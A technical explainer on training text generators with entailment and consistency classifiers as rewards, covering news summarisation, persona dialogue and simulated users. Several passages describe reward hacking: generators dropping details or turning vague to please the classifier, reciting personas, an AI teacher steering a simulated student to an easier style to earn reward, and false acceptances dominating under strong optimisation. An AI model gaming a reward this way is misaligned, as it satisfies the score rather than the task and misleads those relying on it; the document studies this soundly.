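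The generator has to be fairly good at the task before reinforcement learning starts, because this training can only strengthen outputs that the generator sometimes writes. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2022) tested reinforcement learning on six tasks, with and without supervised training first. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning usually worked best. On two of the tasks, building a sentence from given words and describing part of a table, the generator did badly without supervised training and learned to repeat pieces of its input.

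### The objective and the policy gradient

For each prompt, training tries to maximise this quantity:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy of the generator in training, and π_ref is the policy of the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs *y* that the generator writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the generator favours outputs that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient β sets how much the divergence reduces the reward. If the generator writes a summary 8% of the time and the reference model would write it 1% of the time, the logarithm is 2.08. At a β of 0.05, the penalty lowers that summary's reward by about 0.10.

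Without this penalty, the generator can learn to produce odd text that scores well. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a generator to continue film reviews in a positive tone, among other tasks. Removing the penalty raised the sentiment score from 0.605 to 0.859 but made the text less natural, as measured by how improbable it was under an ordinary language model.

An output is a string of separate tokens, so the program cannot trace how a tiny change in the weights would change the classifier's score. The policy gradient avoids this problem by working with the probabilities of the outputs:

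gradient = average over sampled outputs of A(y) × ∇ log π(y)

The term ∇ log π(y) is the direction of change in the weights that makes output *y* more probable. The advantage, A(y), is the output's reward minus the reward expected for that prompt. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Using the raw reward instead would give the same gradient on average, but with much more noise. For example, if all rewards were between 0 and 1, the update would raise the probability of every sampled output, and bad outputs would become rarer only because the probability of good ones was raised more.

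### Estimating the expected reward

A score of 0.6 is poor for an easy article whose summaries mostly get 0.9, but good for a hard one whose summaries mostly get 0.3. Training therefore needs an estimate of the expected reward for each prompt.

Actor-critic methods train a second model, the critic or value network, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the text so far. Roit and colleagues started theirs from the same weights as the generator and replaced the last layer with one that outputs a single number. Because the critic makes a prediction after every token, it helps with credit assignment. If its prediction drops just after the words "built in 1931", those words get a negative advantage, even though the classifier scores only the finished summary. The critic's early predictions are unreliable, so Roit and colleagues trained only the critic for the first 5,000 of their 20,000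 steps to avoid damaging a generator that could already summarise.

A critic is also expensive. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is typically as large as the generator. GRPO does without one by sampling a group of outputs for the same prompt and using their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of output *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four summaries of one article receive these rewards:

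| Summary | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.6, and the squared differences from it average 0.045, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.045, or 0.21. The update makes the first summary more likely and the fourth less likely, and the middle two don't contribute to it. In standard GRPO, every token of a summary gets the same advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods, because each advantage depends entirely on the other outputs in the group. It also notes that standard GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, whereas Roit and colleagues subtract it from the reward.

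Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the classifier. Rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 give exactly the same advantages as those in the table, although gaps of 0.02 may be only noise. With groups of two, the better output always gets 1 and the worse one −1, however close their rewards are (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*). Leaving out the division avoids this, but makes updates smaller on prompts where the rewards vary little. *OR Else* (2026) mentions that GRPO can also be biased towards longer responses, and that a version called Dr. GRPO corrects this.

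GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the generator. Once an output's probability has changed by more than a set share in the direction set by its advantage, further change in that direction doesn't improve the training objective. *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) used a common limit of 20%, with 6 outputs per prompt, a β of 0.05 and 1,000 training steps, to train an 8-billion-weight model to explain answers to Italian medical entrance exams. Part of the reward came from an encoder with 600 million weights, which measured how similar each explanation was to a tutor's. Three language models preferred these explanations to those from a run with a language model as the judge, and the run with the encoder was also more stable. The task differs from entailment, but the results show that a small scoring model can be enough.

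### What the penalty leads to

The objective has an exact solution, which shows how reward and penalty trade off. For one prompt, the objective is the sum over all possible outputs of

π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

where r(y) is the reward. Now define a new policy, π*, by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by a constant *Z* so that the results sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

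Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the generator. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best possible generator is π*. Training that reached this optimum would only reweight outputs the reference model could already produce.

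Roit and colleagues gave their reward, the logarithm of the entailment probability *P*, a weight of 1 − α and gave the KL penalty a weight of α, which amounts to setting β to α/(1 − α). The exponential and the logarithm then cancel:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × P(y)^((1 − α)/α)

The exponent is 9 at an α of 0.1 and 4 at an α of 0.2. If one output scores 0.9 and another scores 0.5, the ratio of their scores is 1.8, so training to the optimum multiplies the better output's probability relative to the worse one's by about 198 at the lower α and about 10 at the higher one. If the reference model wrote the worse output 20 times as often as the better one, the optimal generator would write the better one about ten times as often at an α of 0.1, but would still write the worse one about twice as often at 0.2.

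The same formula predicts when a generator will turn vague. In the Harwick example, the accurate, detailed summary A scored 0.97 and the nearly empty summary B scored 0.99. Even with the scores raised to the ninth power, B gains on A by a factor of only 1.2. But if the classifier were uncertain about a correct detail and gave A a score of 0.5, B would gain by a factor of nearly 470. A generator trained this way is therefore likely to drop mainly the details the classifier is uncertain about, whether or not they are correct.

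In practice, training stops well short of the optimum. GRPO also has a different optimum, which still favours outputs with higher rewards but doesn't follow the exponential formula. Vojnovic and Yun show that the difference comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation and the usual way of computing its KL penalty. They recover the formula by removing the division and using the ordinary KL divergence as the penalty.

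### Entailment as a reward for news summaries

Roit and colleagues published the founding experiment for this method in 2023. They used XSum, a dataset of about 200,000 BBC articles in which each article's opening sentence is removed and used as the reference summary. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model trained on them learns to add unsupported details. The generator was T5-XXL, a text-to-text model with 11 billion weights, which they first trained on the references in the ordinary way. The classifier was another T5-XXL, trained on ANLI.

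The experiments compared two reinforcement learning runs, one with a weak KL penalty (an α of 0.1) and one with a stronger penalty (0.2) and less random sampling. Two further baselines used the same classifier without reinforcement learning. The first trained only on pairs in which the article entailed the reference, which made up 60% of the data. The second trained on all the data, with a phrase before each article to mark whether its reference was entailed. At test time, it always received the phrase for "entailed".

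The table reports the classifier's verdicts, Q² and length for the whole test set. Q² is a separate consistency measure that generates questions from the summary and answers them from the article. The last three columns come from human ratings of 100 summaries, with three raters for each. They give the share of "yes" answers when raters were asked whether the article supports the summary, whether the summary captures the main idea, and whether the summary is concise.

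| Generator | Entailed | Q² | Words | Supported | Main idea | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 63.9% | 41.1 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Filtered data | 74.5% | 43.0 | 20.7 | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Marked data | 71.6% | 43.3 | 20.9 | – | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 48.4 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 54.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

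The human ratings are much better evidence than the rise from 63.9% to 94.7%, which is weak evidence by itself because the same classifier supplied the reward. The share of summaries that raters found fully supported more than doubled, with margins of error of only about five or six points. For the reference summaries, that share was just 23.6%. The generated summaries didn't become mere copies of the article, as the average length of copied passages hardly rose. About 99% of the summaries remained comprehensible.

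The raters were far stricter than the classifier because they were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation. The gap between them was 37 points before training and 38 after. This suggests the classifier was too lenient from the start, and that training did not make its verdicts much less reliable overall. If the generator had improved mainly by exploiting the classifier's errors, the gap should have widened.

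#### What changed in the summaries

To see how the summaries improved, the researchers compared summaries of the same articles from different points in the run with the stronger penalty. They collected 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed between two saved versions of the generator, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". Some of these summaries changed in more than one way. In 27 cases, the generator dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a reason. For example, one summary said that two people were arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy died at a water park, and the later version left out the suspicion. In 13 cases, the generator used a less specific description, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. The main claim changed in 16 cases, and in 8 the generator swapped one person or thing for another.

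The generator therefore most often improved its score by leaving details out. On XSum this did little harm, and the raters thought the shorter summaries captured the main idea more often. But the raters weren't asked whether useful details were missing, and the conciseness question favored summaries that left things out. The results might look worse on hospital notes or contracts, where secondary details matter more.

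#### What the classifier missed

For the run with the weaker penalty, a majority of raters found 39 of the 100 summaries unsupported. In 28 of these, the phrases the raters marked were small additions, usually a name, number, place or job title that wasn't in the article. Five contradicted the article and five were largely invented.

The classifier had accepted most of the summaries that contained small additions. In one, the generator called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. The researchers suspect that the classifier has such facts stored in its weights and so accepts them even when the article doesn't support them. Training cannot remove an error that the classifier doesn't detect, so more steps or a weaker penalty would not have helped with these summaries.

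#### Size and cost

With the stronger penalty, the researchers trained T5 models of 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion weights. Entailment improved in all three, but the smallest model's summaries shrank to about half the length of the references, while the other two models' summaries changed length only slightly. The researchers suggest that a large generator can satisfy several demands at once, and that a large reference model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, so the KL penalty discourages them more. The shortening was avoidable even in the smallest model, since in another run, reported with the main results, its summaries averaged 17.7 words and entailment rose from 52.4% to 79.9%.

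The reward also produced smaller gains when the generator was already consistent. On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, the supervised model scored 94.1% entailment, and reinforcement learning raised this to 99.4%. A published model trained on human preferences for the same task scored 94.6% and wrote summaries about ten words longer.

Each run of the largest model took about 17 hours on 64 Google TPU chips, and finding good settings took 24 such runs. At 32 summaries per step, a 20,000-step run needs 640,000 summaries and a classifier score for each.

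### Filtering the training data

The simplest alternative is to use the classifier once, to choose the texts for ordinary supervised training. In the XSum experiment, this raised entailment by about 11 points, but the score from human evaluation rose by only 4, which is within the margin of error. Marking the texts instead of selecting them did no better.

Comparing the two losses helps explain the difference. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) shows that with rewards of 1 and 0, the first part of GRPO's loss is the same as supervised training on the generator's successful outputs, if we ignore scaling and clipping. The rest of the loss makes sampled outputs less likely, and for failed outputs this is the only effect. Filtering keeps the first part and drops the second, so it doesn't train the generator to avoid its own mistakes. Filtering human-written references,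 as in the XSum experiment, is even less like reinforcement learning, because the generator didn't produce those texts.

Filtering makes most sense as a first stage. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions from retrieved evidence, uses entailment in both of its training stages. The first stage fine-tunes the model on a stronger model's answers, keeping only those that are correct and have a high average entailment score. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards a correct answer only if every claim in it meets an entailment threshold. Each claim is checked separately because, with an average, well-supported claims could make up for an invented one.

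A team with money for more labels has to decide whether to spend it on training examples for the generator or on labels for the reward model. On film reviews, Ramamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a learned reward beat supervised training that used five times as much data. But sentiment is simpler to classify than consistency, so the fivefold difference may not hold for consistency rewards.

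### Picking the best of several outputs

Best-of-*n* sampling does not change the generator's weights. The generator writes *n* outputs for each prompt, and the program returns the one the classifier scores highest. If 30% of a generator's summaries are free of errors, and errors in different summaries are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight will be error-free, though the classifier must score it highest for the program to return it.

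Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, compared this with two kinds of training that used the same checking model. The task was to summarise a patient's stay in hospital from the medical records. The generator was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the checking model labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the records. GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, judged the claims separately. These are the results for 120 prompts from 20 patients:

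| Method | Contradicted claims, checking model | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 |
| Supervised training on the better summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% | 12.8 |
| Best of 8 | 3.4% | 8.3% | 14.4 |
| DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 |

Supervised training on the better summaries again had little effect. Best-of-8 did much better, but most of its apparent advantage came from using the same model to select the summaries and evaluate them. Contradictions fell by about two thirds when measured with that model, but by less than a third when measured with GPT-4o.

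Best-of-*n* is enough when the number of outputs is modest and delays are acceptable, because every answer requires *n* generations and *n* checks for as long as the system is in use. It is also a test that takes little compute to run before training. If people can't see an improvement in the outputs that the classifier ranks highest, training on the same scores is unlikely to produce one.

### Turning scores into preference pairs

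DPO moves the benefit of selection into the generator's weights. It follows from the solution of the penalised objective, in which the reward equals β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for the prompt. When we subtract the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt, the constant disappears. A preference between the two can therefore train the generator directly, with no reward model in the loop. For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) and

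m = β × [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]

At the start, both ratios are 1, so *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41 with a β of 0.5.

DPO suits weak classifiers because the classifier only has to rank two texts correctly, and only in the pairs that the researchers keep. The checking model that Liu and colleagues used was very weak on single claims. Only 29% of its high-confidence contradiction flags were correct. But they sampled eight summaries for each of 2,160 prompts and kept a pair only if the two summaries differed clearly in their total number of flagged claims. The 1,513 preferred summaries averaged 0.5 flagged claims each, and the rejected ones averaged 4.8. A difference of about four flags usually reflected a real difference in consistency, even though many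 of the individual flags were wrong.

The two summaries in a pair also had to contain similar numbers of claims. Without this and related controls on coverage and repetition, the preferred summaries had 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. The generator trained on these pairs repeated itself about five times as much, and GPT-4o found more contradictions in its summaries. DPO on randomly chosen pairs brought almost no improvement, so the gains came from the scores.

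Two researchers compared summaries without knowing which model wrote them and made 100 judgments of factual faithfulness. They favoured the DPO model in 56 and the original model in 18. The improvement was much smaller on records from 1,000 other patients, where the contradiction rate measured by GPT-4o fell from 11.2% to 10.2%.

Preference pairs can also come from corrections. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), the generator revises its own summary with guidance from a hallucination detector. The revision is then used as the preferred output and the first draft as the rejected one. After training, the generator should hallucinate less in its first draft and no longer need the revision step.

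Ye and colleagues chose DPO because using consistency scores directly as rewards for reinforcement learning often made the generator lose its general abilities, unless both it and the scoring model were large. They never saw this with DPO. They paired nearly identical summaries, such as the two most probable ones for an article, so the main difference was often factual. On XSum, a consistency measure not used to choose the pairs rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, a 2019 model with 406 million weights. Newer models started higher and improved less. A small Llama 3 model rose from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model from 82.5 to 83.2.

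Here too, consistency improved but overall quality, as judged by ChatGPT, fell. ChatGPT preferred the starting model's summaries in seven of eight comparisons, mostly because they had more detail.

### Choosing between DPO and reinforcement learning

DPO is enough when a generator already writes both good and bad outputs for the same prompts and one round of scoring can capture the difference. But its preference pairs become outdated as the generator changes, whereas reinforcement learning keeps scoring new outputs. This may be one reason reinforcement learning with the binary reward reduced false claims more than DPO did in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*.

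Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, got the opposite result on a related task. They gave models a passage that contradicted something the models had memorised and measured how often the answer followed the passage. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the rate was 55.8% before training. Five versions of GRPO raised it by 0.4 to 3.6 points, supervised training on conflicting passages by 6.2 points, and DPO by 8.7 points. On a test that resembled DPO's training pairs, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%.

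Much of this difference probably comes from what the methods rewarded. Four of the five GRPO versions rewarded things like a correct answer or citation on passages without conflict, and those scores improved. A model can earn such a reward without learning to prefer the passage to its memory. The fifth rewarded the passage's answer but gained only 0.8 points in a single run.

One possible reason is that the model rarely wrote the passage's answer, so GRPO had little to reinforce, while DPO's pairs supplied that answer. To test this, Gupta and Gupta first used supervised training to make the model write that answer more often. GRPO still added only 0.1 points, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. They limit their conclusion to the recipes they tried, and cite other work in which GRPO improved the use of evidence when the reward measured it directly.

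## Rewarding consistency within a conversation

A conversation often has no source document, so the premise is either an earlier statement by the same speaker or a persona (a short description of the character that the generator has to play). For example, a chatbot contradicts itself if it claims to be a lawyer in one reply and a doctor in a later one.

Each new turn must be compared with all the speaker's earlier turns, so *n* turns produce *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A speaker with 20 turns has 190 pairs, and one with 40 turns has 780. Checking 20 turns against a persona of five sentences takes only 100 comparisons. A small classifier can handle this many pairs, but its mistakes accumulate. If it wrongly labels 1% of consistent pairs as contradictions, and its errors are independent, 85% of fully consistent 20-turn conversations will contain at least one false alarm.

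A summary's source stays fixed, but people in a conversation can change their minds or correct themselves. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that cyclists can't cross the Mill Street bridge, and later writes, "Sorry, I was wrong. Cyclists may still cross." A classifier would be right to label the correction a contradiction of the earlier statement, but a reward based on that label would favour repeating the mistake over correcting it.

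### Contradictions from dialogue

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) introduced Dialogue NLI, a dataset built from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which each crowd worker played a persona of four or five sentences. Annotators reduced each persona sentence to a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog). A program then attached these triples to lines of dialogue with similar wording. It labeled two sentences as entailment if they had the same triple and as contradiction if their triples conflicted, for example if one mentioned three sisters and the other four. This method produced 310,110 training pairs from 10,832 annotated sentences.

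The dataset defines contradiction broadly, as any two statements that the same person is unlikely to make both of. For example, looking forward to a basketball game counts as contradicting a dislike of sporting events, although both could be true.

The best classifier reached 88.2% accuracy on the test pairs. Another model, InferSent, scored 85.7% when trained on Dialogue NLI but 46.4% when trained on the photo captions of SNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.5%. Welleck and colleagues attribute InferSent's lower score with SNLI to the difference between captions and conversation. The wide definition may also have contributed.

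In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) had people write contradictions for a dataset called DECODE. Workers continued an existing conversation so that its last line contradicted something the same speaker had said, and marked the lines it contradicted. They wrote 17,713 such conversations, and the researchers added as many without contradictions. For the test set, the researchers kept a contradiction only if three other people confirmed it. They also collected 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which end with the bot contradicting itself.

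The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa classifiers on both tests, where guessing gives 50%. The classifiers in the first four rows compare the last line with each of the speaker's earlier lines separately and keep the highest contradiction probability. The one in the last row reads the whole conversation at once.

| Training data | Input | Human-written test | Chatbot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | pairs of lines | 77.4% | 73.2% |
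| Dialogue NLI | pairs of lines | 76.5% | 75.3% |
| ANLI, third round | pairs of lines | 81.6% | 70.5% |
| DECODE | pairs of lines | 93.2% | 84.7% |
| DECODE | whole conversation | 96.9% | 70.0% |

The classifier that read whole conversations did best on the human-written test but poorly on chatbots. To find out why, the researchers deleted the contradicted lines, so that the last line no longer contradicted anything. The whole-conversation classifier was then right only 34.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the one that checked lines in pairs. It had apparently learned what deliberately written contradictions tend to look like, much as SNLI classifiers learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction.

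Comparing pairs of lines can fail when a line's meaning depends on what the other speaker said. For example, the answer "Yes, two" can't be checked without the question "Do you have children?"

Even the best classifier raised many false alarms in natural conversation. Only 381 of 8,933 chatbot lines (about 4%) were contradictions. The classifier caught 74% of them, but only 24% of the lines it flagged were contradictions.

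### Choosing replies and penalising contradictions

Researchers first used these classifiers to re-rank candidate replies, as in best-of-*n* sampling. Welleck and colleagues lowered a candidate's score if the classifier found that it contradicted the persona:

new score = *s* − λ × (*s*₁ − *s*ₖ) × *c*

Here *s* is the candidate's original score, *s*₁ and *s*ₖ are the highest and *k*-th highest scores, and *c* is the classifier's confidence in the contradiction, or 0 if it finds none. When λ and *c* are both 1, the top candidate's score drops to that of the *k*-th candidate. Re-ranking reduced the share of chosen replies that contradicted the persona from 32.5% to 9.0% on prompts about possessions and family, and from 17.6% to 4.1% on prompts about likes. The replies came from a fixed list of lines written by people.

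Re-ranking helped much less when a generator wrote the replies. Nie and colleagues used their DECODE classifier to choose among replies sampled from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion weights. Half the test conversations were ones in which the bot had contradicted itself, so the starting rates were high. Before re-ranking, the classifier flagged 29.0% of replies as contradictory, and people found contradictions in 31.8%. Afterwards, the classifier flagged 1.1%, but people still found contradictions in 25.6%, a drop of about a fifth.

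*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) trained the generator itself to avoid contradictions. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, for each token of a good reply, where *p* is the token's probability. Unlikelihood training adds the loss −log(1 − *p*) for each token of a contradictory reply. This loss falls as *p* falls, from 2.30 when *p* is 0.9 to 0.11 when *p* is 0.1. The contradictory replies came from Dialogue NLI, so training required no new samples and no classifier.

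Li and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is lower for text the generator gives a higher probability. Before unlikelihood training, contradictions had a perplexity of 12.5 and neutral replies 36.7, so the generator gave contradictions a higher probability, probably because they repeat words from the premise. Training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9 and that of neutral replies only to 39.4. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose slightly, from 11.4 to 11.9. The effect was weaker when the generator saw a full conversation instead of a single line, with the perplexity of contradictions rising from 35.9 to 63.5. Li and colleagues did not count contradictions in replies the generator wrote freely, so these figures don't show how often it would still contradict itself.

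### Using NLI as a reward for keeping to a persona

*Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used an NLI classifier as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. The classifier compared each reply with every persona sentence, and the consistency score was the highest entailment probability minus the highest contradiction probability. This score made up 60% of the reward, and the other 40% came from a naturalness classifier, which was trained to distinguish human replies from generated ones and updated as the generator changed.

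The table shows what each part contributed. A separate NLI model judged consistency, but its training data also came from Dialogue NLI, so it may make some of the same errors as the reward classifier. The last column measures variety as the share of two-word sequences that were distinct.

| Reward | Contradicts persona | Entails persona | Perplexity | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 13.2% | 34.5 | 8.2% |
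| Consistency only | 7.2% | 17.1% | 41.3 | 5.2% |
| Consistency and naturalness | 5.6% | 19.1% | 29.9 | 12.8% |

With the consistency reward alone, the generator contradicted its persona less but wrote less fluent and more repetitive text. Adding a naturalness reward reversed both problems and reduced contradictions further. A human check of consistency was inconclusive because the judges labelled most of the sampled replies neutral.

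Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, obtained clearer results in human evaluation. Their reward weighted persona consistency at 0.40, relevance to the other speaker's last line at 0.16, fluency at 0.22 and avoiding repeated words at 0.22. Within the consistency term, contradiction counted twice as much as entailment. Seven judges labelled 100 replies from the generator before and after reinforcement learning. The share that contradicted the persona fell from 17.7% to 14.0%, and the share consistent with it rose from 43.7% to 52.7%.

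The NLI model that supplied the reward found contradictions in fewer than 2% of replies both before and after training, so it seems to have missed most of the ones people noticed. For example, after training, a character who did not believe in God and whose wife had left him wrote that he liked going to church to sing with his wife. Most of the improvement probably came from rewarding entailment.

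### Training simulated people over many turns

More recent work trains generators to simulate people over long conversations. Developers use these simulated users to train and test other AI systems, and an inconsistent one can spoil the training. In earlier work on AI teachers, the teacher could easily talk the simulated student into a learning style that was easier to teach, so it earned rewards without teaching better.

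Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained generators to play a therapy patient, a student and a partner in casual conversation. A second language model played the therapist, teacher or other partner and did not change during training. A Llama model with 70 billion weights judged consistency in three ways:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the simulated person's lines that agree with the persona. The judge sees each line without the rest of the conversation.
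- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that conflict with none of the speaker's earlier ones. The judge reads the history once for each new line and lists any conflicts, so a 20-turn speaker needs 19 checks instead of 190.
- Question-and-answer consistency tests whether the generator still gives the right answers to five multiple-choice questions about its persona as the conversation goes on.

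Line-to-line consistency was a poor guide on its own. For two of the three untrained models, it rose in longer conversations while prompt-to-line consistency fell. The researchers suggest that once a character has drifted from its persona, its new lines agree with each other. In one conversation, a character from West Virginia copied her partner's sentence about the parks around Duluth, a city in another state, and kept repeating it, so her later lines agreed perfectly with one another but not with her persona.

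The researchers therefore used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward and scored every line. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, first on existing conversations and then with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits the size of each update. They also tried KTO, which learns from existing lines labelled good or bad. The table gives prompt-to-line consistency in new conversations.

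| Role | Before training | Supervised training | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The paper's abstract reports that inconsistency fell by over 55%, but this figure seems to refer to the 58.5% rise in the consistency score for casual conversation. The share of inconsistent lines fell by 95% in casual conversation, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. Supervised training achieved almost all of the gain in casual conversation, but reinforcement learning made a real difference for the student and the patient. It also helped in long conversations, where the patient's score after 60 lines was 0.877, compared with 0.571 before training.

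The same judge supplied both the reward and these scores, so human ratings are an important check. Thirty people rated lines from the conversations. On prompt-to-line consistency, the judge agreed with them on 75% of lines in casual conversation, 90% for the student and 88% for the patient. The raters agreed with each other only 71% to 75% of the time, which suggests that consistency with a persona is much less clear-cut than consistency with a document. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of the trained generator support the improvement, but their results section doesn't give those ratings separately.

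Some of the judge's verdicts look wrong. One patient had imposter syndrome and attributed his successes to luck. The judge labelled him inconsistent when he spoke of living on borrowed time, one wrong move from disaster, on the grounds that fearing a catastrophe is not the same as attributing success to luck. Rewards based on such verdicts push a character towards restating the persona's exact symptoms.

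Some newer methods score the conversation as a whole. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) trains simulated customers with GRPO. It compares the intended profile with the profile implied by everything the customer has written, and gives all the customer's turns the same consistency score. A second reward scores each turn separately. *MUSE* (2026), which simulates Chinese-speaking users, trains a reward model on a written list of criteria and then uses it to score complete conversations. Both papers simulate users, whereas *CustomerSim*, a 2026 benchmark of simulated shoppers, describes most earlier reinforcement learning for personas as work on game characters and open-ended role-play.

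Checking whether a character's statements agree may still miss much of what makes the character consistent. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) argues that self-consistency checks confirm only surface facts, such as a name or an occupation. A simulated person may describe herself as shy and then behave boldly in every situation. The paper therefore compares each character's answers to a personality questionnaire with the character's behaviour.

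### Reciting, vagueness and refusing to correct mistakes

A generator can satisfy a persona reward by reciting the persona. Mesgar and colleagues average entailment over all the persona's facts, so a reply that supports one of five facts scores about 0.2 and a reply that lists all five scores about 1. They warned that a generator could maximise the consistency part of the reward this way, so they added a relevance part. Song and colleagues' reward needs only one supported fact, but it still favours mentioning one in every reply, whereas only 48% of replies in the human conversations they tested entailed a persona sentence.

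Rewarding a bot for consistency with its persona can make it less responsive to users. Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a later version of BlenderBot on about 42,000 existing replies, with a reward of 1 for entailing the persona and −1 for contradicting it. They compared two ways of weighting the replies, and thirty people talked to each version of the bot. One weighting raised the rating for consistency from 3.67 to 4.30 out of 5 but lowered the rating for quality from 3.20 to 2.77, and several users complained that the bot ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead. The other gave full weight to every consistent reply and raised both ratings, to 3.97 and 3.33.

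A reward that only requires a line not to conflict with the persona can encourage vague replies. Abdulhai and colleagues' judge accepted "Thank you for sharing your passion for nature, Emilia", which almost any character could have written. That line came from an untrained generator, and nobody measured whether training made such lines more common. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained patients at only 35% for informativeness, but there is no score from before training. Rewarding entailment discourages vagueness, and the judges in Mesgar and colleagues' experiment found fewer neutral replies after training. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) rates the quality of simulated conversations on a five-point scale and gives the lowest score to a user who could be anyone.

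Refusing to correct a mistake is an expected failure that has not yet been observed. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes of mind, but did not test whether it does. Their judge is given one line at a time, so it can't distinguish a patient who recovers gradually over 60 lines from one who is cured after a single reply. A line-to-line reward would also penalise the chatbot for correcting its mistake about the bridge.

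## How generators exploit a consistency reward

A classifier that does well on test pairs can still be an unsafe reward, because training pushes the generator toward the highest-scoring outputs, and the classifier may have scored some of those too high by mistake.

### How a few false acceptances take over

Suppose 30% of a generator's outputs are consistent with their sources. A classifier accepts 95% of the consistent outputs, each with a score of 0.90, and wrongly accepts 10% of the inconsistent ones, each with a score of 0.99. Everything it rejects gets 0.10. Of all outputs, 28.5% are consistent and accepted, and 7% are inconsistent but accepted. The classifier classifies 91.5% of the outputs correctly, which would be a good test result.

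The lower of the two KL penalty weights that Roit and colleagues used was 0.1. With that weight and their reward, training to the optimum multiplies each output's probability by the 9th power of its score. With a weight of 0.01, it would be the 99th power.

| Power | Average score | False acceptances among accepted outputs | Consistent outputs among all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.39 | 20% | 30% |
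| 2nd | 0.90 | 23% | 76% |
| 9th | 0.93 | 37% | 63% |
| 99th | 0.99 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The average score rises in every row, but the share of consistent outputs more than doubles at first and then falls almost to zero. Moderate training with this classifier would be worthwhile, but the score alone would not show when to stop.

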